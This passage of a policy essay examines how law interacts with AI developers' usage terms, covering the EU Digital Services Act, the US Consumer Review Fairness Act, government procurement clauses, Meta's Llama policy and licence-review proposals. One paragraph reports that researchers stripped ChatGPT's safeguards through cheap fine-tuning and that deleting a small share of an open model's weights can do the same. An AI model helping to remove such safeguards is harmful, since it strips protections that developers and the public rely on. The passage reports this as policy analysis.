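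The woman in the picture could argue that her interests count under Article 14 even though she has no account. Article 14 also protects users from arbitrary enforcement, whereas American law largely leaves enforcement to the company's discretion. But the article covers services that carry, cache or store information supplied by their users, and a chatbot generates much of its content itself. The article applies more clearly when a model is part of a social network. In January 2026, for example, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into how X had deployed Grok.

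Hugging Face also stores what its users upload, so Article 14 should apply to its own content rules. Article 14 does not oblige it to enforce every restriction in every model's licence, because those terms belong to the uploaders.

### Terms that the law overrides

Some laws void private restrictions. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 protects individuals who have accepted a standard-form contract and want to review the company's product or conduct. It expressly covers a "performance assessment". A clause forbidding a safety researcher to publish her findings about a model would probably be void if she had signed up as an individual, though there are exceptions, such as for trade secrets.

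The Act neither requires the developer to keep her account open nor permits her to generate forbidden content to test the model. It would therefore protect her published findings without providing the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

Governments also override terms when they buy software. US procurement rules have long made certain clauses unenforceable, such as an agency's open-ended promise to cover the supplier's losses, because agencies may not commit money that Congress has not approved. In 2018 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for civilian agencies, adopted a rule against suppliers making material changes to terms on their own. Under such a rule, a developer cannot add a significant ban during a contract by updating its website.

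Those rules did not prohibit usage limits. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies buying large language models to ask suppliers for their acceptable use policies, so that officials would see the limits before they bought. In March 2026, after the break with Anthropic, the GSA published a stricter draft clause for civilian contracts. It would require suppliers to license AI systems for any lawful government purpose and prevent those systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies.

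The draft clause binds nobody until it becomes part of a contract. If agencies used it, a benefits office could use a model to make decisions about claimants that the developer forbids but the law allows. Elected officials would then answer for those decisions, but claimants would lose the protection of the developer's ban even where Congress had not yet written a rule to replace it.

### Meta's policy as an answer to a government agency

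In early 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, requested public comment on models with downloadable weights. It asked, among other things, whether such models could reduce equity in systems that affect people's rights or safety, in fields such as healthcare and housing. Henderson and Lemley quote Meta's response, which pointed to its developer guides and said, "it's why the Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy prohibits specific high risk use cases".

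The policy did prohibit some of those uses, but the agency had asked about effects, which are hard to infer from the existence of a ban. Within months, Reuters reported on the Chinese military research with Llama, which Meta's policy had not prevented. Meta's guides for developers were probably a better answer to the agency's question, since a hospital trying to avoid biased results would have some reason to read them.

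The NTIA's report that July did not recommend restricting open weights at the time, but one possible measure it mentioned was for an agency to "require review and approval of model licenses" before a developer released the weights. Officials could then require a ban on intimate images and remove clauses that only protected the developer from competition. But an approved licence would be no better than an unapproved one at binding someone who received the weights without it. The agency would have to check what happened after release, and if it was doing that, it might as well enforce its own rule.

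### Statutes or private terms

Henderson and Lemley want statutes, "not private fiat", to distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. They argue that private terms discourage honest research, restrain competition and give companies something close to copyright in material nobody owns. They are "of two minds", because weaker terms would leave developers with fewer ways to prevent harm.

They advise developers to put more effort into technical safeguards, though their own evidence shows how fragile these can be. Researchers removed ChatGPT's safeguards by retraining it through OpenAI's customisation service for less than a dollar. With an open-weight model, deleting 3% of its weights can be enough. A statute would therefore still need investigators and penalties for people who remove the safeguards, although this does not make private terms any stronger.

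Private terms can restrict some speech that American legislatures cannot. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election deepfakes. Most of the policies in Klyman's survey banned misinformation or disinformation. A company may refuse to generate such material on its own service, and the Supreme Court has allowed courts to enforce private promises not to publish information (*Cohen v. Cowles Media*, 1991).

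Private terms can go further than legislation, and some developers have used them to restrict lawful political campaigning. This advantage largely disappears if the government makes developers adopt the terms. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A licence-review scheme that required a ban on political falsehoods would invite this objection. Whether the government required the ban matters much less for faked intimate images, which legislatures can probably ban themselves.

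Supporters of private terms also say that companies can change them quickly, and most of the terms that Newman and Sawicki studied let the provider change them unilaterally. Stable Diffusion carried use restrictions when its developers released it in August 2022. Congress did not pass the Take It Down Act until spring 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones.

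The developer of a hosted model can announce a new ban and start refusing requests the same day. It can relax a ban just as quickly, as Meta did for American defence agencies. When the terms for downloadable weights change, old copies usually keep the old terms, as they did with vcr. A statute takes longer to pass, but it can apply to every copy from the day it comes into force.
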